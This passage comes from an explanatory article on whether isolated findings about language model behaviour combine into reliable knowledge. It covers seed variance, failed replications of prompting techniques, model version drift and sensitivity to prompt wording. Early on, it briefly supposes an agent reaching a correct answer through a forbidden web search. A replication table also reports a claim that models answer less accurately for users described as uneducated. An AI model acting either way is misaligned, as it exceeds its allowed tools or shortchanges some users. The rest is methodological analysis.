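# Whether isolated findings about language model behaviour can be combined into reliable knowledge

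## What a finding is and what it means to combine findings

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called a prompt, and continues it. During training, the program processes an enormous amount of writing and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products of this kind. Many companies also run language models as agents, which search the web, run code and work on long tasks with little supervision.

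Researchers learn how a language model responds to prompts by experiment, much as psychologists study people, because no programmer wrote down what its responses should be. Two common methods are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a fixed scoring rule, and controlled experiments, in which researchers change one thing, hold everything else constant and compare the results. Thousands of papers now report what language models tend to do, and a typical one covers a single behaviour in a few models with a few prompts. It is much less clear what these papers establish together, and in particular whether someone who knew all of them could predict what a model will do in an untested case.

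### Findings and their settings

A finding is a claim that a language model does something, or that a change alters what it does. Studies differ in what they count as behaviour. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a basic model's behaviour is its output. An agent's behaviour can also include the actions that lead to the output, and some researchers look at the intermediate steps as well. An agent that uses a forbidden web search to reach the right answer therefore behaves well only if researchers count the output alone.

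Every finding comes from a setting, meaning one complete combination of model, prompt, task, scoring rule and date. The date matters because companies change the models behind their online services, sometimes without notice. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, writes $m_{A,\theta,D}$ for a model instance, which is a system with architecture $A$ (the layout of the network), starting parameters $\theta$ (the numbers it holds before training) and training data $D$. Two instances can share an architecture and a dataset and still differ because their starting parameters differ. Trott notes that the definition could also include particular prompts, though this would make comparison even harder. Research on behaviour has to include them anyway, since the output depends on the prompt.

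Write $y(s)$ for the score that a model gets in setting $s$, and $y(s+a)$ for its score in the same setting after some change $a$, such as an extra sentence in the prompt. The effect of the change is

$$\Delta_a(s) = y(s+a) - y(s)$$

A study measures the effect $\Delta_a(s)$ only in the settings $s$ that it used, although people easily drop the $s$ when they talk about an effect. People who say the effect holds more widely are claiming a scope, a range of settings over which $\Delta_a(s)$ keeps its sign or roughly its size.

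The same dependence turns up in a more general definition. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, treat a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the prompt, for example whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. They measure how much the rule explains by how far it reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$H(\text{output}) - H(\text{output} \mid \text{rule})$$

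Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. Both terms are averages over some distribution of prompts. A rule may therefore explain much of a model's behaviour on ordinary requests and almost none of it on gibberish, so we can only say how good the rule is for a given distribution of prompts.

Claims about one model and claims about models in general need different evidence. Studying GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, is enough to describe GPT-2. But a researcher who draws conclusions about language models from it is treating it as a sample from a population, and Trott points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. Ordinary grammar hides this difference. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) observes that "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children,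 and "language models do X" is vague in the same way.

### One finding, with its conditions written in

Suppose a paper reports that language models' accuracy on arithmetic word problems rises from 70% to 78% when the prompt tells them to check their work. At first, this seems to be a fact about language models and the value of checking.

According to the methods section, the researchers tested two models, both from one developer, through an online service during one week in March. The finding about "language models" is therefore based on only two of them, which the developer may since have replaced. The problems were 500 school exercises in English with whole-number answers, so the result may not hold for fractions or for Portuguese. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, which they put at the end of the prompt: "Check your work, then finish with the answer."

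The scoring rule is a more serious problem for the finding than the limits on its scope described so far. A short script compared the last number in each output with the correct answer. Without the extra sentence, the models often solved the problem but then added a closing remark that repeated another number from the exercise, so the script marked those solutions wrong. With the extra sentence, they finished with the answer. The measurement is still correct, but some of the eight points, perhaps all of them, may have come from how the outputs ended rather than from checking.

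In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2025) concludes that authors must often narrow their causal claims to "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output Y." In the invented case, even that sentence must also specify the scoring rule.

### Three senses of "combine"

Researchers may want to collect the findings on one question. If twenty groups test the checking instruction, someone can pool their results and report the average effect and how much it varies between studies.

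Or they may want to predict a case where several findings apply at once. For example, a company plans a prompt that contains the checking instruction, five worked examples and a long policy document. One study has measured the effect of each part separately, but the company wants to know how well the model will do with all three.

Researchers may also want one theory that explains why each finding holds. For example, checking and worked examples may both help because they lead the model to write out more steps before it answers. If so, one fact explains both findings, and the theory should also predict where neither effect will appear.

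Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. We can know the average effect of each ingredient very precisely without knowing what the ingredients do together. A formula that forecasts scores well may explain nothing, and a theory can explain every known result but be too vague to forecast a number.

In pooling, prediction and explanation, researchers combine evidence about a model. A separate line of research tests whether models can combine facts themselves, for example whether a model that has learned who wrote a novel and where that author was born can name the birthplace of the novel's author.

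### Newell's complaint

The worry that good experiments may not combine into reliable knowledge is older than language models. Its best-known statement is *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973). Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence who also worked in psychology, was commenting on the papers from a psychology symposium. He thought they were excellent but could not see how to put them together.

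Newell's "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win" lists 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered, including the moon illusion and chess players' memory for positions. It also lists 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. Thirty more years at the same rate would add roughly a hundred phenomena and forty questions, and Newell doubted that the result would be a science of the mind. The title compares this research to the parlour game in which a player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions, but the psychologists' questions never seemed to get settled.

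One of Newell's examples concerns people who hear a different series of items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from the left ear and then everything from the right than to report the items in pairs. An early explanation was that switching between ears takes time. Hundreds of papers later, a new article proposed that the difference came from how long each item had to be held in memory. Newell was confident that this article would not settle the question either.

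Newell gave two reasons why findings failed to accumulate. First, people can use quite different methods for the same task, so an average across them may describe none of them. Second, when psychologists cited earlier experiments, they reported only the answer to some either-or question and left out the details. In Newell's words, "Innumerable aspects of the situations are permitted to be suppressed." A later reader then cannot tell whether two experiments agree, conflict or are about different things. He proposed three remedies, all of which would require researchers to relate experiments more closely to one another.

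Newell anticipated the objection that every science starts out with scattered results, and answered that other sciences had not had to study a subject that changes its method with its goals and with small details of the task. Fifty years later, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, judged that little had improved. Their main example is research on whether a group outperforms the same number of people working alone. After a century of experiments the answers still conflict, and nobody can say how similar any two of the experiments are, because they were not designed to be compared. They allow exceptions, such as the study of auctions, where theory and experiment have built on each other.

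Newell did not extend his complaint about psychology to artificial intelligence, his other field, where he wrote that people kept arriving with programs that did everything the earlier programs did and more. That is still a fair description of language models, but knowledge about how they behave is closer to the psychology he complained about. Holtzman and colleagues ask how the field can avoid proposing a new explanation for every observed difference. In software engineering, according to *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two papers may both study automatic program repair while sharing few constructs, baselines or assumptions. Language models, like Newell's subjects, can also get the same score in different ways. Lin describes a test of social understanding on which LLaMA2-70B beat both GPT-4 and human participants. The model had a fixed tendency to answer that a character did not know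 something, which happened to be the right answer on that test.

The comparison with psychology is imperfect, partly because researchers who hold a copy of a model can rerun it from the same state as often as they like, while a psychologist cannot return a participant to their state before the experiment. Holtzman and colleagues count this among the reasons models should be easier to study than most complex systems. Researchers lose this advantage when a company withdraws the model.

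### The sceptical argument

Newell mostly missed explanations. The details that he saw researchers suppress also cause trouble for prediction, and there the difficulty takes the form of an argument with five premises:

1. Each study shows an effect in its own setting.
2. Effects depend on settings.
3. Different studies fix different settings.
4. Effects can alter one another when they occur together.
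5. No accepted theory says which features of a setting matter.

Hence a list of true findings does not by itself license a prediction about a new case.

The first premise is close to a definition, but the second needs evidence, such as a case in Lin's review. One researcher reported that GPT models faced with moral dilemmas preferred to save more lives and put humans before animals. When two others changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. If effects never changed with the setting in this way, it wouldn't matter that studies fix different settings, because a result found in one would hold in the others.

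Studies fix different settings, often for no particular reason. Almaatouq and colleagues trace this to researchers' habit of designing each experiment to test one theory. When the theory doesn't cover some detail, researchers treat the detail as irrelevant, choose something convenient and may not record the choice. If two such studies disagree, there are at least three possible explanations: the effect really differs between the two settings, the theories behind the studies conflict, or one of the results is wrong. Readers usually can't tell from the papers which explanation is correct.

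The fourth premise concerns the company with three ingredients in its prompt. For two changes $a$ and $b$, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

$$I_{ab}(s) = \Delta_{ab}(s) - \Delta_a(s) - \Delta_b(s)$$

Suppose the checking instruction adds eight points and worked examples add seven, in both cases only because the outputs now end with the answer. Together they might still add only eight, since both fix the same problem. The interaction would then be $8 - (8 + 7) = -7$ points. It also equals $\Delta_a(s+b) - \Delta_a(s)$, the change in the effect of $a$ when $b$ is added to the setting. An interaction is therefore one way an effect can depend on its setting. It should still have its own premise, because someone could test the checking instruction on a hundred models without ever combining it with worked examples.

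The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. With a theory of which features matter, a researcher could ignore the rest and apply a finding to any setting that matched on the important ones. Without one, there are too many settings to test. Almaatouq and colleagues calculate that if each feature has only two values, 8 features give 256 possible experiments and 30 give more than a billion.

Some features of a finding's setting matter more than others. In over 25,000 runs of language model agents on scientific tasks, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to the underlying model and 1.5% to the scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and organises its work. But this finding has its own setting too, and it does not show whether scaffolds matter as little in customer service, for example. Trott finds no coherent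 theory of when results about the inner workings of one model extend to another. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) describes organising fragmented, task-by-task test results into a common space of capabilities as an unresolved problem.

The argument concludes that a list of findings cannot justify a prediction by itself. The justification has to come from something else, such as tests across a wide range of settings or a well-supported account of why the effect occurs. This does not undermine the individual findings or imply that predictions based on them will fail. In practice, the problem matters more when the effect varies more. An effect that changes by one point from setting to setting is fairly safe to carry over without a theory, but one that reverses when someone relabels the options is not.

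## Whether a finding survives repetition

The sceptical argument assumes that each study shows an effect in its own setting. But a published result can instead come from a lucky run, an error in the code or a decision to report the best of several attempts. Researchers check for these problems by repeating the study, which can mean three different things.

In a rerun, researchers give the same questions to the same model with the same prompt and scoring rule. In a reproduction, another team uses the original study's data, code and models to try to get the same results. In a replication, researchers test the same claim on newly collected data.

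If reruns agree, the score did not depend on luck, but it may still measure the wrong thing. In the arithmetic example, the script would reject the same correct solutions every time. A successful reproduction shows that the published numbers follow from the published procedure, including any mistakes in it. A successful replication supports a broader claim, because the effect appeared again after some conditions changed.

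Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If reruns give different scores, a single score is not good evidence. But a reproduction can fail because a file is missing or a company has changed the model. When a replication fails, the original claim may be false, or true only in a narrower range of cases, or the new study may have been too small to detect the effect.

### Identical runs with different scores

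A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early on can change the rest of a long solution. The picks depend on a number called the random seed, which researchers can set.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on mathematics, running each model with 20 random seeds. Scores on one test, AIME'24, varied by up to 15 percentage points between seeds. That test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the paper recommends averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

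Over ten runs on 30 problems from 2024, the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The standard error of the average is therefore about $4.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.5$ points, which is precise enough for many comparisons. But that precision applies only to those 30 problems. The same model averaged 22.3% on the 2025 problems, and more runs on the 2024 problems could not have revealed this difference.

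Several published improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues measured them this way. OpenRS had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Its three models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, hardly more than the starting model's 28.7%. DeepScaleR, trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, did improve, reaching 37.0%. Gains from fine-tuning, meaning further training on worked solutions from larger models, also held up across the tests.

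A gain can also be confirmed by a rerun but disappear on new problems. Reinforcement learning raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME'24 from 20.7% to 28.0%, averaged over ten seeds. On AIME'25, the trained model, Oat-Zero, scored 8.8% and the original model scored 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the training suited the older problems in particular.

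The study also checked two reported behaviours. Longer answers were again more likely to be wrong, even when the model had not reached its output limit. The second behaviour was "diversity collapse", in which training improves a model's first attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. It did not appear consistently. Still, DeepScaleR's advantage over its starting model on AIME'24 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. That case would fit a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning helps less when the model gets more attempts.

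*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Klein and Arora, 2025) compared eleven strategies for getting a model to reason and repeated every experiment ten times. Two strategies each averaged 25.0 on the benchmark's quality score, but their confidence intervals were ±1.1 and ±4.5. If each had been run only once, either could easily have appeared better than the other.

Potamitis and colleagues then clarified the prompts and improved the software that extracts the answers. The score for simply asking the question rose from 3.0 ± 0.8 to 31.3 ± 0.7. They emphasise that the changes made the results more stable, but the intervals narrowed only slightly, while the averages rose by 8 to 32 points. Before the changes, ten runs had agreed closely on a score that was due in large part to unclear instructions and misread answers, a problem that repetition alone would never have exposed.

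### Reproducing published studies

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The researchers repeated each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500. They reproduced two in part and none in full, and could not reproduce the other three.

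Most of the 85 findings were never tested, usually because scripts were missing, software versions were unspecified or the code had ordinary bugs. These obstacles are not evidence for or against the findings. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps across 640 papers. It also found that the badges conferences award to papers that share their materials do not guarantee that the code will run.

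The five repeated studies are more informative. One had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other programming languages. In 15 repetitions, Angermeir and colleagues obtained a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. Random variation between runs cannot explain the gap. The original paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. The original number may be wrong, or it may have been right for a different version.

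A partly successful replication can be just as hard to interpret. In a study of how well GPT-3.5 detects security flaws, about two-thirds of the published results fell within the range of the new ones. But for one prompt, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so a wide range of published values would have counted as a match. A study of software that organises computer logs gave stronger evidence, because 25 of 32 results fell within much narrower ranges and the others were close.

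### What closed models prevent

The missing version of GPT-4 is an example of a wider problem with closed models, which Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* as systems that take in text, process it by a hidden procedure and return text. The company can update the model without notice or add hidden instructions, filters or web search, so researchers who see a score change cannot tell whether the language model itself has changed.

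A model's behaviour can change greatly between versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can reproduce findings about them. If a replication on a later model fails, the earlier finding may still have been true.

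OpenAI lets researchers request a fixed version of a model and promises not to make changes that affect its outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well it keeps this promise in practice. Michaelov and colleagues recommend open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. Even these models can give different results. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one open model on five computer clusters, its AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points, even though they averaged over several seeds.

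There are good reasons to study closed models, and Michaelov and colleagues accept many of them. Hundreds of millions of people use closed products, and research on how those products affect their users has to study the products themselves. One harmful answer is enough to show that a system can give harmful answers. If a closed model finds a mathematical proof, others can check the proof even after the model is no longer available.

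The existence claims and the proof do not depend on what the model will do next. But a hospital that plans to use a closed product has to assume something about the product's future behaviour, and testing an open model instead would measure a different system. In practice, such a user can record the version and date, and repeat the test after each update.

### Five prompting techniques, tested again

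For *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) collected new data in June 2024 on five additions to prompts that earlier studies had linked to changes in models' performance. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The questions came from five benchmarks covering common sense, arithmetic, science, questions that need several unstated steps, and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

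Vaugrante and colleagues hand-picked 150 questions from each benchmark because many of the available questions were faulty. In one benchmark, 10.9% of the questions had punctuation errors that a simple script could find. The researchers asked each model to put its final answer after a marker, and scored the answers with text matching, GPT-4o and manual checks.

| Technique | Addition to the prompt | Original claim | Replication |
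|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | "Let's think step by step" | 35.93% average improvement | About 0% |
| Expert prompting | A description of the model as an expert | Better answers 48.5% of the time | +1%, not significant |
| Sandbagging | A biography of a very educated or very uneducated user | Less accurate answers for uneducated users | −1% with either biography, not significant |
| Emotional prompts | For example, "This is very important to my career" | "Relative performance improvement of 115%" | +1%, not significant |
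| Re-reading | The question a second time | 2.5–2.7% average gain | Significant gain on the two Llama 3 models only |

Li and colleagues claimed an improvement of 115% from emotional prompts, but they had tried eleven emotional phrases and based their comparison on whichever worked best. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the published results over all eleven phrases, the relative improvement was 2.58%. Their own replication found about 1%, which is close to the original data and mainly contradicts the way Li and colleagues presented it.

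Two of the other replications tested slightly different claims from the originals. The expert-prompting study had judged the overall quality of answers, including helpfulness, while the replication counted correct answers. The sandbagging study had used a benchmark of truthfulness, while the replication used one of reasoning. Such differences are common. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, a survey of methods that add further prompts around an unchanged model, found that studies used many different benchmarks and models.

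### How much a null result shows

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. If a model answers $n$ questions with the technique and another $n$ without it, and its accuracy is about $p$ both times, the 95% interval on the difference is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 150 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error for the difference between two accuracies is about 9 percentage points. A single model's result on a single benchmark could therefore miss a useful gain of five points. It could also show a difference that is due to chance. Step-by-step prompting lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama 3 by 11.33% on one benchmark, which was statistically significant. But this was one of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and chance alone would produce one or two significant differences among them.

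The intervals are much narrower when the results are pooled, at about ±4 points for one model on all 750 questions and about ±1.7 for all six models together. The second interval should be somewhat wider because the six models answered the same questions, but it still rules out an average gain anywhere near 36% from step-by-step prompting in these models on these questions.

The replication is much less conclusive about re-reading. The original study found an average gain of 2.7% on GPT models, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 750 questions. Vaugrante and colleagues measured a 2% gain for Claude 3 Opus, which is not significant but is close to the original figure. The technique may work on more models than the two that showed a significant gain.

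Vaugrante and colleagues could have got a more precise estimate from the same data. Each model answered the same questions twice, so they could have used a paired test, which uses only the questions where the result changed. The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, and the chi-square values they report are consistent with a test that does the same. If 10% of the results changed, pairing would shrink the interval for 150 questions from ±9 points to about ±5.

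### When the baseline moves

A finding can also fail to replicate because models have changed since the original study. Kojima and colleagues' 2022 study of step-by-step prompting tested models of the GPT-3 generation. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers have since trained models to reason step by step by default. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the instruction and 931 with it, but its accuracy was almost the same. If they are right, the effect disappeared because the score without the instruction, $y(s)$, rose to about the level of the score with it, $y(s+a)$, and the 2022 finding could still be true of the models in that study.

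This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often did not reason unprompted. In one example it gave a wrong one-word answer. The instruction helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4o, but the gain was still not significant, and a gain of tens of points would have been obvious. The original study also used different tasks, and a meta-analysis discussed in the section on pooling examines which tasks benefit.

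The journal version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025), adds two older models, Vicuna and BLOOM, on which a shifted baseline should matter less. It also adds a sixth technique, in which the model rephrases the question before answering. It concentrates on zero-shot techniques, which give the model no worked examples, and its title is narrower than the first version's "looming replication crisis". It reaches the same overall conclusion and finds almost no significant differences, although an overall result could hide a gain in one or two older models.

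Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) provide better evidence for the shifting baseline in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They tested a technique similar to re-reading, giving seven models the whole prompt twice. When they told the models not to reason, repetition improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and worsened them in none. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, it improved results in 5 of 28, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in the rest.

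Leviathan and colleagues explain this by the fact that a model processes a prompt from left to right. The first part of the prompt cannot draw on anything that comes later, but if the prompt is repeated, every part of the second copy can draw on the whole question. When models reason, they often begin by restating the question, which would give them much the same benefit. This may be why re-reading did little for most of the models Vaugrante and colleagues tested, which were allowed to write as much as they liked. However, the original re-reading study had reported a gain of 2.9% even with step-by-step reasoning, which does not fit this explanation.

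Baselines can also fall. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) repeated part of an earlier study of code generation. GPT-4o scored 6.5 points lower on average than in the original study, on the same 195 tasks and with the same three kinds of prompt. Adding two worked examples raised its score by 3.9 points in the original but by only 1.3 in the replication.

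Rudyk and colleagues kept the wording of these prompts, so the drop does not come from the sensitivity to wording described in the next section. But they also capped the length of the answers and may have used a different version of GPT-4o. The gain from worked examples was smaller for GPT-4o than for the older GPT-3.5, but larger for Qwen2.5 than for its predecessor Qwen2. These differences are uncertain too, since even the largest of the four gains, for GPT-3.5, was only seven to nine extra tasks out of 195.

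## Whether a finding carries over to other prompts and tasks

Vaugrante and colleagues gave every model the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", so their replication is strong evidence about that sentence but weaker evidence about asking for step-by-step reasoning in general, which people can do in many ways. The 750 questions raise the same problem, since few people want to know how models do on those particular questions.

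Prompts and test questions are usually samples from a larger population. Statisticians call a feature of an experiment fixed if the conclusion concerns only the values that the researchers tried, and random if those values are a sample from a population that the conclusion is about. Treating a prompt as fixed is reasonable for a company that will send only that exact prompt to a model. But a researcher who treats the prompt as fixed and then draws a conclusion about prompts in general claims more than the analysis supports.

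### An old mistake in the study of language

Psychologists have had this problem with the words they use in experiments. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) describes an imaginary brain-imaging study that could be titled either as a comparison of a brain region's response to "chair", "house" and "tree" with its response to "run", "pay" and "speak", or as a comparison of its response to nouns and verbs. The results might look the same under both titles, but the second covers thousands of words that nobody tested. Most researchers would still choose the second, because they have no interest in "chair" as such. The paper quotes the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who had observed half a century earlier that many studies of verbal behaviour have "little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the exact words used.

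Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulated experiments to measure how often it leads to false positives. They examined the two usual statistical tests, one that treats only the participants as a sample and one that treats only the words as a sample. In extreme cases, each test gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%.

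More data can worsen the error that comes from ignoring variation between stimuli. In simulations where this variation was moderate, Westfall and colleagues compared the usual analysis, which ignores it, with one that accounts for it. The second analysis reduced the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Extra participants reduce the uncertainty that the usual analysis reports, although they add no information about other stimuli. A benchmark with thousands of questions and one prompt is unbalanced in the same way.

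Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, replied that researchers can control the variation between items by matching or counterbalancing them, and need not analyse participants and items separately. With language models, researchers can do this by pairing the answers to each question with and without a change to the prompt. But the effect of the change may still differ between questions, and matching does not remove that variation. For example, an instruction to check the work might help on long problems and do harm on short ones.

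### How much one prompt can show

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average effect of telling a model to check its work, over all reasonable wordings of the instruction and all school arithmetic problems. The researcher draws $P$ wordings and $N$ problems at random and averages the results. The variance of the estimated effect is then approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}$$

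Here $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation of the effect across wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is its standard deviation across problems. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Suppose the instruction's effect has a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings and 50 points across problems. The larger figure is plausible because each problem is marked right or wrong, so the instruction can only change the score on it by −100, 0 or +100 points. If it changes the score on a quarter of the problems, raising it about as often as lowering it, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 100^2} = 50$.

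With one wording and 10,000 problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2}{1} + \frac{50^2}{10{,}000}} = \sqrt{25 + 0.25} \approx 5.0$$

An analysis that treats the wording as fixed drops the first term and gives 0.5. A measured gain of 4 points would then look like eight standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence, when it is really less than one. More problems cannot fix this, because the 25 under the square root stays there however large $N$ becomes. More wordings can:

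| Wordings | Standard error with 500 problems | Standard error with 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

A study with 25 wordings and 500 problems is therefore about twice as precise as one with a single wording and 10,000 problems. It need not require more model runs, since the researcher can give each wording its own 20 problems instead of running every wording on all 500.

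The formula leaves out random differences between runs and the possibility that a particular wording happens to suit particular problems. The error from both shrinks as the researcher tests more pairs of wording and problem.

A study with a single wording also provides no estimate of $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, so researchers cannot correct its standard error afterwards. In the replication of step-by-step prompting, the pooled result had a margin of about ±1.7 points for the one sentence tested. If the effect also varied by 5 points across wordings there, the margin for step-by-step instructions in general would be about ±10. That still excludes the original average gain of 36%, but it does not exclude a gain of five points, which many users would want.

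### Which prompts belong to the population

Tal Yarkoni, who co-wrote the brain-imaging paper, extended Clark's argument to psychology as a whole in *The generalizability crisis* (2022). He argues that a study's tasks, instructions and laboratories are samples, just as its words are, and that psychologists routinely make general claims using statistics that treat them all as fixed. One of his examples is a large replication of verbal overshadowing, the finding that people who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it. Many laboratories took part, but they all used the same video of a bank robbery, so the replication estimated the effect precisely for that video and gave almost no information about other faces and events.

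Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reject Yarkoni's diagnosis. They point out two established ways to judge how general a claim is. Falsificationists put forward a general claim and try to refute it, and confirmationists look for evidence that supports it. They argue that Yarkoni's proposal requires defining the population of all possible ways to measure a concept, which nobody can do. They also argue that a concept is more than the ways of measuring it.

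Part of this objection also applies to prompts. $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ depends on which wordings count as part of the population, and will be larger if they include misspelt instructions, rude ones and ones in Portuguese. A researcher who asks a language model for 25 paraphrases has sampled how that model paraphrases, which may be quite unlike how people write. For some claims the population is concrete, as when a company draws prompts at random from those its customers have sent. But a researcher testing a claim about "asking a model to check its work" has no list of wordings to draw from, so the standard error applies only to the kinds of wording the researcher chose to include.

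Despite this objection, the standard error of 0.5 is too small for any population of wordings if the effect varies between wordings at all. The falsificationist approach also depends on someone trying to refute the claim. In psychology this can take years and a new group of participants, but a researcher can try another 25 wordings on a language model in an afternoon. There is therefore little reason to publish the general claim first and wait for others to test it.

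### Large changes that average out

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, measured how much small changes in wording matter on individual questions. They tested GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions with four options each. They ran every question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt specified a format for the answer, and another left that instruction out. The third began "Please answer the following question", and the fourth began "I order you to answer the following question".

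On single questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 percentage points between the "Please" and "I order" prompts. The differences went in both directions and balanced out over the whole benchmark. Meincke and colleagues highlight the ten largest differences in each direction. These are too large to be luck, even though they were picked as the extremes from roughly 200 questions. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of a difference is at most about 7 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference above 25 points on any of the questions.

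Politeness has almost no average effect, so $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is small for this kind of change. It still makes a difference on many individual questions, sometimes a large one, because the effect of a wording depends on the question. The formula leaves out this dependence. A researcher who reports averages over many questions can mostly ignore these shifts, but they matter to someone who asks a model only one question. No one has a rule for telling in advance which questions go better with "Please".

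The same runs can make the models look very different depending on how they are scored. A question can count as solved if the model is right in most of the 100 runs, which suits a user who asks repeatedly and takes the majority answer, or only if the model is right every time. Meincke and colleagues write that the models did no better than random guessing by the strict standard. This comparison is too harsh on the models, because a guesser gets a quarter of four-option questions right on one try but would practically never get the same question right 100 times in a row. Still, the models did score lower by the strict standard than by the lenient one, and a score from a single run would not have shown this.

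### From one set of questions to another

Small changes to a question can matter as much as changes to the instructions around it. Lin cites tests of whether models can work out what a character in a story believes, where a minor edit, such as replacing an opaque container with a transparent one, could make performance collapse. Researchers often try to deal with this by testing a model on questions that differ from those used in training. If the model does well on these too, they conclude that it has learned the task and not a shortcut that happened to work on the training questions.

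Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether success on one such set predicts success on another. They trained models on natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies the logical relation between two sentences, for example whether the first implies the second. The models were trained on a small number of examples from one dataset and tested on seven others.

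The answer to a simple question, which of two models generalises better, turned out to depend on the test set. In the first version of the study, Boglioni and colleagues trained OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B, two openly available models of similar size, on 128 examples from a dataset called SNLI. Both then scored at least 96% on new SNLI questions. On three of the other datasets, where guessing gives 50%, they scored as follows:

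| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A paper that used only SciTail would have reported that OPT generalises much better, and a paper that used only WNLI would have reported the opposite.

The main analysis is more demanding. Models that do better on the training dataset also tend to do better elsewhere, so scores on any two test sets will rise and fall together for an uninteresting reason. To remove it, Boglioni and colleagues saved each model at many points during training and scored every saved copy on all eight datasets. They then predicted the copy's score on each test set $d$ from its score on the training dataset, and kept the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

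$$e_t^d = s_t^{d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{train}})$$

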